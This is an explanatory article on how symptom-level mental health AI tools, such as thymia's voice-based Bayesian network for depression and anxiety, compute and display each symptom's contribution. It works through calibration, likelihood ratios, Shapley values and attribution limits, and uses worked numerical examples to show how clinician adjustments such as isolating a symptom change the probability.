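# Clinician Oversight of Mental Health AI Through Visible and Adjustable Symptom Contributions

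## How a symptom-based assessment tool works and what the clinician can change

Some AI tools for mental health assessment give their results in two layers, symptom estimates and a condition probability. Symptom estimates describe how likely or how severe symptoms such as poor sleep, low mood or worry are. The condition probability is the probability that the person has depression, an anxiety disorder or some other condition. Because the layers are separate, the tool can show each symptom's contribution, which is how much its estimate raises or lowers the condition probability. A clinician can also change a symptom estimate, or remove it from the calculation, and see the new probability.

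No blood test or scan can settle a diagnosis of depression. Clinicians rely on what patients tell them and on signs they notice, such as a flat tone of voice or slow speech, some of which software can measure. But if a program returns only "depression: 78%", a clinician has little to examine and can do little except believe it or ignore it. One proposed remedy is to show how much each symptom contributed to the result and let the clinician adjust those contributions. Whether this leads to better judgements, or makes it clearer who is responsible for them, is a harder question than whether software can do it.

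*A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, February 2026) describes a system that estimates 15 symptoms and two condition probabilities from short voice recordings. The system comes from the London company thymia. Two of the paper's six authors founded the company, three work for it, and the sixth has been its paid consultant, though not on this study. The company also has a commercial product. An April 2026 press release from Speechmatics and thymia, *AI can now understand health signals from 15 seconds of your voice*, advertises more than 30 "health signals" and describes thymia as pursuing approval for medical devices.

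### The questionnaires behind the estimates

Both layers of the research system are based on two short questionnaires. The eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8) covers symptoms of depression: loss of interest or pleasure (anhedonia); low mood; sleep problems; low energy; appetite changes; feelings of worthlessness; poor concentration; and unusually slow movement or speech, or restlessness. Respondents rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Totals range from 0 to 24, and researchers commonly treat 10 or more as a sign of current depression.

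The GAD-7 does the same for generalised anxiety disorder. Its seven items cover nervousness, uncontrollable worry, excessive worry, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and fear that something awful might happen, and the maximum score is 21. According to *Psychometric Properties of the General Anxiety Disorder 7-Item (GAD-7) Scale*, its developers started with 13 items and kept the seven that correlated best with the total score.

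A high total is not enough to diagnose depression. Kroenke, Strine and colleagues, in *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009), looked at 17,040 people in a US telephone survey who scored 10 or more. About half met the questionnaire's own rule for major depressive disorder, and another 24% met its rule for a milder depressive disorder. Both the totals and these results come from the same answers, and nobody gave the respondents a diagnostic interview to check them. A clinician making a diagnosis would also have to rule out physical illness, ordinary bereavement and a history of mania.

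The PHQ-8 also leaves out the ninth item of the longer PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Researchers often drop this item when they have no direct contact with participants, as in the fully remote trial *Digitally managing depression*. Because thymia's system takes its symptoms from the PHQ-8 and GAD-7, it doesn't estimate suicidal thoughts. The clinician has to ask about them separately, even if the display of contributions looks complete.

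The sleep item covers trouble falling asleep, trouble staying asleep and sleeping too much in one question, so a high score doesn't show which of these the person has. People also interpret the question differently. Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, asked people to imagine that they overslept nearly every day and were comfortable with it. The correct answer is 0, because the instructions ask how often a problem has *bothered* the respondent. Only 54.7% of a general sample and 15.5% of a sample of people with depression answered 0, and three quarters of the depression sample chose the maximum score of 3. A sleep score may therefore reflect how often a sleep pattern occurred, whether or not it bothered the person. The speech system was trained on answers to the same questionnaire, so its sleep estimate has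 the same ambiguity.

### From two recordings to two probabilities

The person first reads aloud Aesop's fable "The North Wind and the Sun", a standard text in phonetics because it contains a wide range of speech sounds. They then describe their mood over the past two weeks. Each task takes about a minute. Software transcribes the speech and measures how the voice sounds and how the speech is timed (its rate and pauses, for example). For the mood answer, it also measures what the person said, including details such as the use of first-person pronouns.

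These measurements go into 45 small neural networks, three for each of the 15 symptoms. For poor sleep, one network uses the sound and timing of the reading task, another uses the sound of the mood answer, and the third uses the words of that answer. Each network outputs a probability between 0 and 1 that the person has had the symptom on at least half of the past 14 days. Norbury and colleagues needed this stage because there are far too many raw measurements for the next model.

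The team then removed the less informative networks. The supplement to the preprint, which Norbury, Fairs and colleagues (2025) posted in December under the same title as the paper, lists the 31 that remain. Sleep and low energy each have all three networks, appetite has one, and every other symptom has two. No symptom depends on words alone, a rule that guards against a weakness of the mood task. Someone who says "I've hardly slept" has more or less answered the questionnaire, but a word-based model has nothing to detect when someone prefers not to mention it.

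The outputs of the small networks feed a Bayesian network, a model of variables joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. The variables are the two conditions, the 15 symptoms (each with four severity levels, matching the questionnaires' 0 to 3 scores) and the 31 speech-based predictions. Arrows run from conditions to symptoms and from symptoms to predictions. The tables show, for example, how common severe sleep problems are among people with and without a given condition, and how often a given small network returns a high number for people with severe sleep problems.

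In use, the tool works against the direction of the arrows, starting with the speech-based predictions and using the rules of probability to calculate a probability for each severity level of each symptom and for each condition. It calculates all of these together, so the estimates affect one another. For example, strong signs of low mood raise the probability of depression, which in turn raises the estimate for poor sleep. Describing the tool as adding up finished symptom estimates is therefore not quite accurate, though it is adequate for many purposes.

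Six more arrows join symptoms directly, for instance from low energy to anhedonia and from trouble relaxing to restlessness. Earlier studies also found a strong link between sleep problems and low energy, but the final network has no arrow between them because the team found that indirect links were enough to reproduce many of the known associations.

The system also has its own definition of "depression". People in the training data counted as having depression if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 *and* reported ever having received a mental health diagnosis. They counted as not having it if they scored below 10 and reported no diagnosis. The anxiety definition works the same way with the GAD-7. People with a high score and no diagnosis, or a diagnosis and a low score, fall into neither group, and the final test results for depression cover 1,489 of the 2,431 people in the test set. No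 clinician assessed anyone for the study. The condition probability is a prediction of questionnaire answers combined with self-reported history, which is related to but not the same as what a psychiatrist would conclude.

The last step is calibration, which adjusts the tool's probabilities to match observed frequencies. If 100 people each receive a probability of 70%, about 70 of them should have the condition. The Bayesian network's raw probabilities were somewhat off, so the team used a separate group of 6,325 people to fit a correction. It maps each raw probability to the frequency found at that level, and the clinician sees the corrected number.

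### Three more measures

Calibration is different from how well a model tells people with a condition from people without it, which researchers usually measure with the AUC. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it. Suppose two people with depression score 0.8 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each person with depression with each person without it gives four pairs. The person with depression scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would not change the AUC, because the order stays the same, but it would make calibrated scores too low. thymia's system reached an AUC of about 0.84 for depression and 0.71 for the sleep symptom.

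A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a finding is in people with a condition than in people without it. *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* reports that 83% of people with generalised anxiety disorder score 8 or higher on the GAD-7, compared with 16% of people without it. Dividing 0.83 by 0.16 gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. Multiplying the odds of having the disorder before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, where odds are p/(1−p) and p is the probability. If one in five people at a clinic has the disorder, the odds before the test are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After a score of 8 or higher, the odds are 0.25 × 5.2 = 1.3, which is a probability of about 56%.

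In Norbury and colleagues' test data, where about 30% of people had depression, a positive result with a likelihood ratio of around 5 raises the probability of depression to roughly 67%, a bit more than double. Norbury and colleagues mistakenly write that such a ratio makes a person five times more likely to have the condition.

Multiplying odds is awkward with 15 symptoms, so tools usually show contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which can be added instead. In the GAD-7 example, the starting log-odds are −1.39 and the high score adds 1.65, giving 0.26. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%. Adding separate contributions this way is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other among people with the condition and among people without it, and symptoms such as poor sleep and fatigue often are not.

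### The client who was up at night

Norbury and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a clinician could use the tool. A client completes the speech tasks, and the system returns moderate to high probabilities of depression and anxiety. The clinician looks at the contributions and sees that high severity estimates for sleep and fatigue account for most of the result. The clinician then learns from talking to the client that they have slept very badly for the past week or so because they were caring for an unwell dependent. The clinician decides that the poor sleep has more to do with the client's circumstances than with their mental health, and isolates the sleep symptom. The software disconnects it from the rest of the network, so that it no longer counts for or against either condition, and recalculates the probabilities.

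The sleep estimate in this story is correct, since the client has been sleeping badly. The clinician accepts this but rejects the inference from poor sleep to depression. The clinician also isolates only one of the two symptoms that drove the result. Nights spent looking after someone would also explain the fatigue, but the fatigue estimate continues to raise both probabilities unless the clinician deals with it separately.

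An earlier thymia system offered a different control. Fara, Hickey and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Networks for the robust and unbiased prediction of depression*, trained a network on speech, facial video and a memory game from 1,336 people, and proposed that a clinician could ask about a symptom such as sleep and enter the answer as a known fact. Supplying the true value of one symptom improved the predictions of depression and of the remaining symptoms. For the client who was up at night, this control would tend to raise the probability of depression, because the clinician would be confirming a symptom, whereas isolating the symptom removes its influence. The same conversation could therefore justify opposite changes, depending on whether the clinician treats the bad nights as a symptom to confirm or as a result of the client's circumstances that week.

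The case shows what the tool can do, but Norbury and colleagues did not give clinicians the control, compare their assessments with and without it, or check whether the recalculated probabilities were more accurate. They call for validation against clinicians' diagnoses and for usefulness testing with practitioners and service users.

### What oversight asks of the clinician

The clinician in this story does several jobs that require different information and can fail separately, so "correcting the AI" is too broad a description.

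The clinician has to notice when an estimate is wrong. If the client had slept well but the system returned a high estimate for sleep problems because of a hoarse voice or a noisy room, the display would not show the error. The clinician can use a large contribution to decide which estimate to check first, but has to check it against a source outside the tool, most obviously by asking the client.

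In the vignette, the clinician has to judge whether a correct estimate is relevant, and better measurement would not remove that task. Even a perfect sleep estimate would not explain why the client is awake at three in the morning. But a clinician who accepts the first ordinary explanation could remove a real sign of illness from the calculation. Someone worn out by caring for a relative, for example, may also be depressed.

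The clinician can then change the result in two ways. The first is to change an input, by adjusting a symptom estimate or isolating a symptom, after which the tool recalculates the probability of the condition. The second is to override the tool's final result with a different one. Suppose a clinic follows up everyone whose probability of depression is above 50%, and isolating sleep lowers a client's probability from 72% to 61%, which is still above the threshold. A clinician who is convinced that the client does not have depression must now either override the result or look for more symptoms to remove. Changing inputs until the expected number appears is effectively an override, even though it looks more disciplined. In an honest adjustment, the clinician makes a judgment about one symptom and lets the tool recalculate the probability, even if the result is unwelcome.

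Finally, someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether to refer the client, explain the decision to them, and defend it later if it turns out badly. Software can record that a clinician isolated the sleep symptom, and when, but the reason has to come from the clinician, who learned about the unwell dependent by asking.

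## How a symptom's contribution to the probability is calculated

The simplest method starts from how common the condition is and adds the log-odds from each piece of evidence in turn.

### Adding up the evidence

The rule, which follows from Bayes's theorem, is the one behind the earlier GAD-7 example:

log-odds after the finding = log-odds before it + log(likelihood ratio)

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), calls the last term the weight of evidence. He and Alan Turing had used it during the Second World War to help break the German navy's Enigma cipher. The weight of a finding should depend only on how probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The final probability should depend only on that weight and the initial probability. Together, these requirements mean that the weight must be based on the ratio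 of the two probabilities of the finding, called the likelihood ratio. If weights should also add up, the weight must be the logarithm of that ratio, though the unit can be chosen freely.

In an invented example, 30% of people at a clinic have depression. Poor sleep affects 80% of the people with depression and 30% of the others. The tool cannot observe sleep directly, so it gives a "high" or "low" reading. The reading is high for 60% of poor sleepers and 25% of everyone else.

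A person with depression can get a high reading in two ways. They may sleep badly and the tool picks it up (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48), or they may sleep well and the tool gives a false alarm (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). Together that makes 53%. The same sum for people without depression is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 35.5%. The likelihood ratio of a high reading is therefore 0.53/0.355 = 1.49, and its logarithm is 0.40. Suppose the other symptoms together double the odds, which adds log 2, or 0.69. With the starting log-odds of log(0.3/0.7), the total is

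−0.847 + 0.401 + 0.693 = 0.247

which corresponds to a probability of 56%. The contribution of sleep is 0.40. If the tool could detect poor sleep perfectly, the ratio would be 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 and the contribution 0.98, so errors in the sleep reading cost more than half of the evidence. A low reading would contribute −0.32.

A contribution of 0.40 in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. It raises 30% to 39%, 46% to 56%, and 90% to 93%. Equal differences in probability cannot represent equal amounts of evidence, which is another reason to express contributions in log-odds. Good illustrates this with three increases of 25 percentage points: from 50% to 75%, from 75% to 100%, which amounts to certainty, and from 90% to 115%, which is impossible.

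Turing measured weights of evidence in decibans, and Good thought one deciban was about the smallest amount of evidence a person could notice. The +0.40 for a high sleep reading equals 1.7 decibans. This evidence is often misleading, because 35.5% of people without depression also get a high reading. In *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, Good (2003) recalls a result of Turing's that he calls "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". If weights of evidence follow a bell curve, evidence that favours the truth by 9 decibans on average (a likelihood ratio of about 8) will still favour the wrong hypothesis about one time in six.

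Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, has the same additive form. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

log-odds = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

If x₁ is 1 for a high sleep reading and 0 for a low one, the weight for sleep in the example is 0.40 − (−0.32) = 0.72. This is larger than 0.40 because it is the contribution of a high reading relative to a low one, whereas 0.40 is the contribution relative to no reading. Both numbers are correct, and a display that shows either should state what the high reading is compared with.

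Kelly, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*, chose logistic regression because a clinician can trace the link between an answer, its weight and the prediction. Their model, built on data from 1,068 patients of a Danish online clinic, combines questionnaire answers into scores and uses the scores to predict which of four treatments the clinic's psychologists chose. GLADYS, a 1984 system for patients with indigestion, had already displayed a table of the findings for and against its conclusion, according to *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference*. Seymour, Green and Vaz, in *Making better decisions* (1990), applied the GLADYS designers' scoring method to breathing complications after surgery. The method combines Bayes's theorem with logistic regression, and clinicians need no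 mathematics to use it.

The sleep example makes assumptions that a real tool may not meet. The 30% starting probability has to match the rate of depression in the clinic. Where only 10% of people have depression, the same two contributions lead to 25% instead of 56%. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) recommends displaying the starting odds separately for this reason, though some of the ten machine learning practitioners interviewed struggled with the idea of a prior probability. The example also assumes that depression affects the sleep reading only through sleep. If a depressed person's flat voice raises the reading directly, the sleep contribution includes information that isn't about sleep, which researchers call leakage. The least realistic assumption is that the sleep reading and the other symptoms are independent pieces of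 evidence, which they must be for their contributions to be added.

### When symptoms overlap

People who sleep badly are often tired, so high sleep and fatigue readings tend to occur together. Suppose 54% of people with depression and 30% of others get a high sleep reading, and the same percentages get a high fatigue reading. Each reading alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If 48% of people with depression and 24% of others get both, the ratio for the pair is only 2.0, which raises a probability of 30% to 46%. Multiplying the two separate ratios would give 3.24 and overstate the probability as 58%.

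The weights of findings can still be added if each new finding counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones. In Good's rule, the weight of two findings is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given the first*. Counting the same finding again therefore adds zero. If sleep comes first, it contributes 0.588 and fatigue contributes 0.105, for a total of 0.693. If fatigue comes first, it contributes 0.588 and sleep contributes 0.105, although nothing about the client determines which comes first.

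The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging each symptom's contribution over all orders. With two symptoms there are two orders, so each symptom's contribution is (0.588 + 0.105)/2, or 0.35. With 15 symptoms there are over a trillion orders, but the calculation needs only one result for each of the 32,768 subsets of symptoms.

| Way of counting | Sleep | Fatigue | Sum |
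|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading alone | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Sleep first, then fatigue | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Fatigue first, then sleep | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Each as the last to be added | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

(The sums use unrounded numbers.)

Several of these are defensible because they measure different things. 0.59 is how much the sleep reading would contribute if the clinician knew nothing else. 0.11 is how much the result would fall if the tool lost the sleep reading but kept the fatigue reading. The Shapley value, 0.35, comes from splitting the total evenly between two symptoms that contribute equally. The shares add up to the total, which suits a bar chart, but they don't predict what happens when the clinician removes a symptom. Someone who sees 0.35 beside sleep would expect its removal to lower the probability from 46% to 38%, but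 the probability falls only to 44% because the fatigue reading supplies most of the same evidence.

The Shapley value also depends on how missing inputs are filled in, because most models cannot run without them. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common ways to do this. Suppose the model has the fatigue reading but not the sleep reading. The "observational" version averages the model's output over the sleep readings typical of people who are equally tired. The "interventional" version uses the sleep readings of people in general, ignoring the link with fatigue. The observational version accounts for the fact that tired people tend to sleep badly, but it can give credit to an input the model never uses because that input is correlated with one it does use. The interventional version avoids this problem, but it runs the model on combinations of symptoms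 that hardly anyone has.

A tool could also report a single contribution of 0.69 for "sleep and fatigue" instead of dividing it between the two symptoms. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues allow such groups in their method, mainly to spare the user a long list of inputs. When symptoms overlap, grouping them also avoids an arbitrary split, but it gives the clinician less help in deciding which of the two estimates to check.

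### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that, for many models, a large positive contribution for sleep does not imply that a slightly lower sleep estimate would lower the probability of depression. A clinician who sees such a contribution will probably assume that it does.

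The main theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over a comparison group, the baseline. It is linear if an input's contribution depends only on that input's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. SHAP, the best-known family of methods based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

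Suppose a model's only input is a sleep estimate between 0 and 1, and the client's estimate is 0.7. Completeness alone requires the contribution to be the output at 0.7 minus the average output. If this difference is 0.4, the contribution is 0.4 whether the model's curve is rising at 0.7 or has peaked at 0.6 and is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model with any behaviour near the client's estimate and any contribution, by changing the curve elsewhere until the average gives that contribution.

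The result limits how well a test can work if it uses only the contributions to decide, for example, whether the output rises or falls with the sleep estimate near this client. The test's sensitivity and specificity, each measured on the model where it does worst, cannot add up to more than 1, a total that a coin toss also reaches.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the client's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the client and to follow a few straight-line segments elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. Contributions do show how the output will change in linear models, which are not flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

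This is a worst-case result, so the methods might still work well on most models that people actually train. For a simple family of curves with one randomly drawn coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the sign of the contribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested how well contributions show whether the output responds to an input and which direction of change raises the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

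*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls this theorem unsurprising because nobody expects a simple sum to capture a highly complex model. That seems a little unfair, since the curves in the proof are not complex. *Sum-of-Parts* also shows that contributions can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs include a single group of correlated features, which is closer to the problem of sleep and fatigue. It proves a positive result for contributions assigned to whole groups.

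The theorem's consequences for symptom-based tools depend on the model. An additive model is safe on the log-odds scale, because lowering a symptom estimate that has a positive weight always lowers the result. thymia's Bayesian network is a less clear case. The theorem does not apply to it directly, because its inputs are not continuous (the team sorted the output of each small neural network into four bands) and its structure limits the shapes it can take. However, the theorem does cover the kind of neural network that supplies those inputs.

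As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the input, running the model again and looking at the result. In their example with ten continuous inputs, a reliable answer takes about 20,000 runs. With 15 symptoms at four severity levels, trying every possible change to one symptom at a time takes 45 runs. A tool that recalculates after each adjustment can therefore show the clinician directly what a change would do, so nobody has to infer it from a bar chart.

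### Contributions from a Bayesian network

In an additive model, the contributions are terms in the calculation. A Bayesian network with links between symptoms has no such terms, so a developer has to extract the contributions by running it repeatedly. One way is to run the network with all the evidence, run it again with the evidence for one symptom left out, and take the difference in log-odds. This gives the symptom's contribution when it is added after all the others. Running the network on every subset of the symptoms lets the developer calculate the Shapley value, which is the symptom's average contribution across every order in which the symptoms could be added.

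Neither number shows the path from the evidence to the condition. *A framework to explain Bayesian models* makes the same criticism of general-purpose methods such as SHAP, which can identify the evidence that matters but not its path through the network. This path can affect a symptom's contribution. For example, thymia's network has an arrow from low energy to anhedonia, so strong signs of low energy can account for some of a client's anhedonia and leave less of it for depression to explain. The contribution of anhedonia may then shrink even though its estimate has not changed.

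The evidence in thymia's system is speech-based predictions, not the symptoms themselves. A developer could therefore calculate sleep's contribution by withholding the three sleep predictions or by removing the sleep symptom from the network, and would have to choose which result to report. The preprint by Norbury and colleagues lists "explicit reporting" of each symptom estimate's contribution as an advantage of their approach, but gives no formula for it in the methods or supplement. The accompanying figure is a toy example with a few of the depression symptoms. A clinician could not tell from this whether a bar for sleep shows the effect of the sleep reading alone, its effect when added last, or its average effect across orders. In the example with sleep and fatigue, these three values were 0.59, 0.11 and 0.35.

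With more than one condition, a symptom's contribution also depends on which alternatives are being compared. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues distinguish evidence for flu as opposed to no flu from evidence for flu as opposed to a cold. Similarly, if poor sleep is equally common in depression and in anxiety disorders, it can favour depression over no depression without helping to choose between depression and anxiety. Side-by-side charts for the two conditions would both show a positive bar for sleep, and a reader could easily think that sleep had helped to tell them apart.

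Calibration then changes the probability again. thymia's correction is a rising, step-like curve, the average of ten curves fitted by isotonic regression. The contributions add up to the raw log-odds, not the corrected figure displayed. Suppose the correction turns a raw 56% into 50% and a raw 46% into 44%. In the first worked example, the contributions still add up to 0.247, but the displayed 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero. Removing the sleep reading lowers the raw log-odds by 0.40 but the displayed log-odds by only 0.24. On a flat part of the curve, removing a symptom with a clearly positive contribution might not change the displayed percentage at all.

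A correction that only scaled and shifted the log-odds would avoid this, because it would scale every contribution by the same factor and the contributions would still add up. With isotonic regression, a developer can show contributions to the raw score and say so, or calculate Shapley values for the corrected output. The second option gives bars that add up to the displayed result, but their sizes depend partly on the shape of the correction curve. Norbury and colleagues do not say which they would use.

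### Contribution and cause

A symptom's contribution describes how the model uses that symptom to calculate its output. A symptom can contribute without causing the condition or even being related to it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to determine whether a given blood pressure is unusual. Age then receives a contribution, even though age alone does not help predict the disease. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Suppressors get nonzero Shapley values, and they get nonzero weights even in a plain linear model, so using a simpler model does not solve the problem. In Good's terms, the weight of evidence from age is zero by itself but not zero given blood pressure.

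A pure suppressor is unlikely among the symptoms in the PHQ-8 and GAD-7, since each is more common in people with the conditions. One is easier to imagine among the speech measurements. For example, a person's accent may be unrelated to depression but still help a model interpret the length of their pauses.

Sleep presents a different difficulty. Norbury and colleagues defined depression using the PHQ-8 total, which includes the sleep score. Part of the association between poor sleep and "depression" in this system is therefore arithmetic and would exist even if sleep and mood had no effect on each other.

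The network's arrow from depression to poor sleep does not establish that depression causes poor sleep, because a network with that arrow reversed could reproduce the same frequencies and give the same contribution of 0.40. Norbury and colleagues acknowledge that finding the direction of effects between symptoms requires repeated measurements of the same people, which their data do not include. They cite studies with such measurements for two of the six arrows that join symptoms directly.

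This matters most when a clinician uses the chart to decide what to treat. Haufe and colleagues warn that treating a symptom may change a model's output without changing the condition. If a client with depression starts taking sleeping pills, the sleep reading may fall and lower the model's probability of depression, whether or not the depression has eased.

Contributions are also hard to check against the individual patient. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, contrast psychiatry with radiology. If a program diagnoses a collapsed lung and highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor can see the mistake. If it predicts a risk of suicide and highlights a history of suicidality, the doctor has no objective way to confirm that this history contributes to the patient's present state. The worked example has the same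 problem. A high sleep reading adds 0.40 both for the client in the earlier vignette, who was up at night with an unwell dependent, and for someone who lies awake because of depression. The calculation uses only how often poor sleep occurs in each group, not the reason for it.

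## What happens to the probability when a clinician changes a symptom estimate

In the worked example, a high sleep reading and the other symptoms together gave a 56% probability of depression. Suppose the clinician asks the client about sleep and wants to adjust the sleep estimate. This can mean several different operations, which here give probabilities ranging from 20% to 70%.

### Four ways to adjust one estimate

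Each calculation starts from the evidence other than sleep. At this clinic, 30% of people have depression, which is odds of 0.429, and the other symptoms double the odds to 0.857. The clinician's change to the sleep estimate determines which likelihood ratio to multiply 0.857 by.

Poor sleep affects 80% of people with depression and 30% of others, so if the clinician confirms that the client sleeps badly, the ratio is 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. The odds become 2.29 and the probability rises to 70%. The result changes even though the clinician agrees with the tool, because the high reading was only an unreliable sign of poor sleep and the clinician has replaced it with the fact. The reading no longer counts, since in this model it depends only on how the client sleeps.

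If the client turns out to sleep normally, the ratio is 0.2/0.7, or 0.286. The odds fall to 0.245 and the probability to 20%.

Isolating sleep amounts to a ratio of 1. The odds stay at 0.857, which is 46%.

The clinician may also want to record that the poor sleep is real but has another cause. Suppose, again using invented figures, that among people who look after a sick relative at night, 95% of those with depression and 80% of those without it sleep badly. The ratio is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, which gives odds of 1.02 and a probability of 50%.

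| What the clinician records | Likelihood ratio | Contribution of sleep (log-odds) | Probability of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (high reading stands) | 1.49 | +0.40 | 56% |
| Poor sleep confirmed | 2.67 | +0.98 | 70% |
| Sleep is normal | 0.29 | −1.25 | 20% |
| Sleep isolated | 1 | 0 | 46% |
| Poor sleep is real, client is a carer | 1.19 | +0.17 | 50% |

A sleep severity of zero means that the patient sleeps normally, which is evidence against depression and has the largest contribution in the table. A clinician who set it to zero because they thought sleep shouldn't count would therefore get a probability of 20%, when leaving sleep out would give 46%. A severity slider alone doesn't let a clinician enter the decision in the carer vignette.

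Confirming or denying a symptom also treats the client's answer as certain. Suppose people describe their sleep correctly nine times out of ten, and the tool weighs the answer together with the reading. The probability of depression is then 68% instead of 70% for a client who reports poor sleep, and 31% instead of 20% for one who reports sleeping well. The second change is larger because the answer contradicts the high reading. Among people with depression, this combination is about as likely to come from a poor sleeper who denies it (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.048) as from a good sleeper with a false reading (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.045). Entering a denial as fact could therefore be a serious mistake for clients who play down their symptoms.

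### The do-operation

Norbury and colleagues isolate a symptom with a *do-operation*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed to distinguish observing that a variable has some value from making it have that value. Ordinary probability does not make this distinction. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but if someone pushes the needle down by hand, its position is evidence only of the push.

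Pearl writes the observation as P(depression | sleep = poor) and the operation as P(depression | do(sleep = poor)). In the example, arrows run from depression to sleep, from sleep to the reading, and from depression to the other symptoms. The probability of any combination is therefore a product of four terms:

P(depression) × P(sleep | depression) × P(reading | sleep) × P(other symptoms | depression)

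Entering an observation fixes sleep at "poor" and keeps all four terms. The sleep term is then 0.8 with depression and 0.3 without it, which gives the ratio of 2.67. The do-operation also fixes sleep at "poor" but deletes the sleep term, because something outside the model now determines how the client sleeps. The reading term is the same with and without depression, so it cancels. Only the starting odds and the other symptoms remain, and they give 46%. Setting sleep to "normal" by a do-operation also gives 46%.

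In the graph, the do-operation cuts every arrow that points *into* the symptom. This removes the symptom's influence on the diagnosis only because the arrow runs from condition to symptom. If the developer had drawn the arrow from poor sleep to depression, the do-operation would leave it in place, and do(sleep = poor) would give 70%, the same as confirming poor sleep. Both versions would display a contribution of 0.40, so the clinician could not tell from that number which one was in use. Yet the same button would lower the probability in the first version and raise it in the second.

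### When a symptom affects other symptoms

Sleep is an easy case in thymia's network because no arrow connects it directly to another symptom. Five of the 15 symptoms have arrows to others: low energy, appetite changes, worthlessness, trouble relaxing, and slowed or restless movement. A do-operation on low energy removes the arrows into it from depression and appetite changes but keeps its arrow to anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure. Low energy can therefore still affect the probability of depression by changing how anhedonia affects that probability.

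Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 70% of people with depression and 30% of people without it have low energy. Among people with depression, anhedonia affects 90% of those with low energy and 60% of those with normal energy. Among people without depression, it affects 50% of those with low energy and 10% of those with normal energy. If a client has both symptoms, the likelihood ratio is (0.7 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.5), or 4.2, which raises the probability of depression from 30% to 64%.

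The clinician now isolates low energy. If the software keeps energy at "low", the ratio for anhedonia is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the probability falls to 44%. Anhedonia then counts for less too, because exhaustion accounts for part of it in the model. If the software sets energy to "normal" when it cuts the arrow, the ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6, and the probability rises to 72%, because anhedonia in someone with normal energy is strong evidence of depression. If the software discards the client's energy value but keeps the arrows, the ratio is 0.81/0.22, or 3.7, and the probability is 61%.

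An isolation control for these five symptoms therefore needs a rule for the symptom's value as well as its arrows. Norbury and colleagues give no such rule, and their example uses sleep, where the value makes no difference. For a client worn out by caring for someone, the low energy is real, so keeping the value at "low" seems right. Even then, the 44% depends on whether the arrow from low energy to anhedonia is correct. Norbury and colleagues drew that arrow because studies that followed people over time found that increases in low energy tended to come before increases in anhedonia. This suggests, but does not show, that low energy produces anhedonia.

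### When isolation discards real evidence

If two causes can produce the same effect, learning that one is present makes the other less likely. Researchers call this *explaining away*. In the sleep example, learning that the client is a carer reduces the contribution of poor sleep from 0.98 to 0.17. Isolation reduces it to zero, which is correct only if the client would be equally likely to sleep badly with or without depression.

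That is nearly true for someone whose relative needs help every two hours, but not for someone who gets up once and then lies awake until morning. The clinician could ask whether the client sleeps well when someone else covers the night, or whether the sleep trouble began before the caregiving. The PHQ-8 covers two weeks, and the client in the vignette had been up at night for only about one week.

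Caregiving may itself raise the risk of depression. The 50% in the table assumes that carers are equally common among people with and without depression. If they made up 15% of people with depression and 10% of the others, being a carer would have its own likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the probability would be 60%, higher than the 56% before the conversation. The new information would then weaken the evidence from sleep but add separate evidence for depression. In this example, any likelihood ratio for being a carer above about 1.26 would produce a net increase. A clinician who isolated sleep and made no other adjustment would report 46%.

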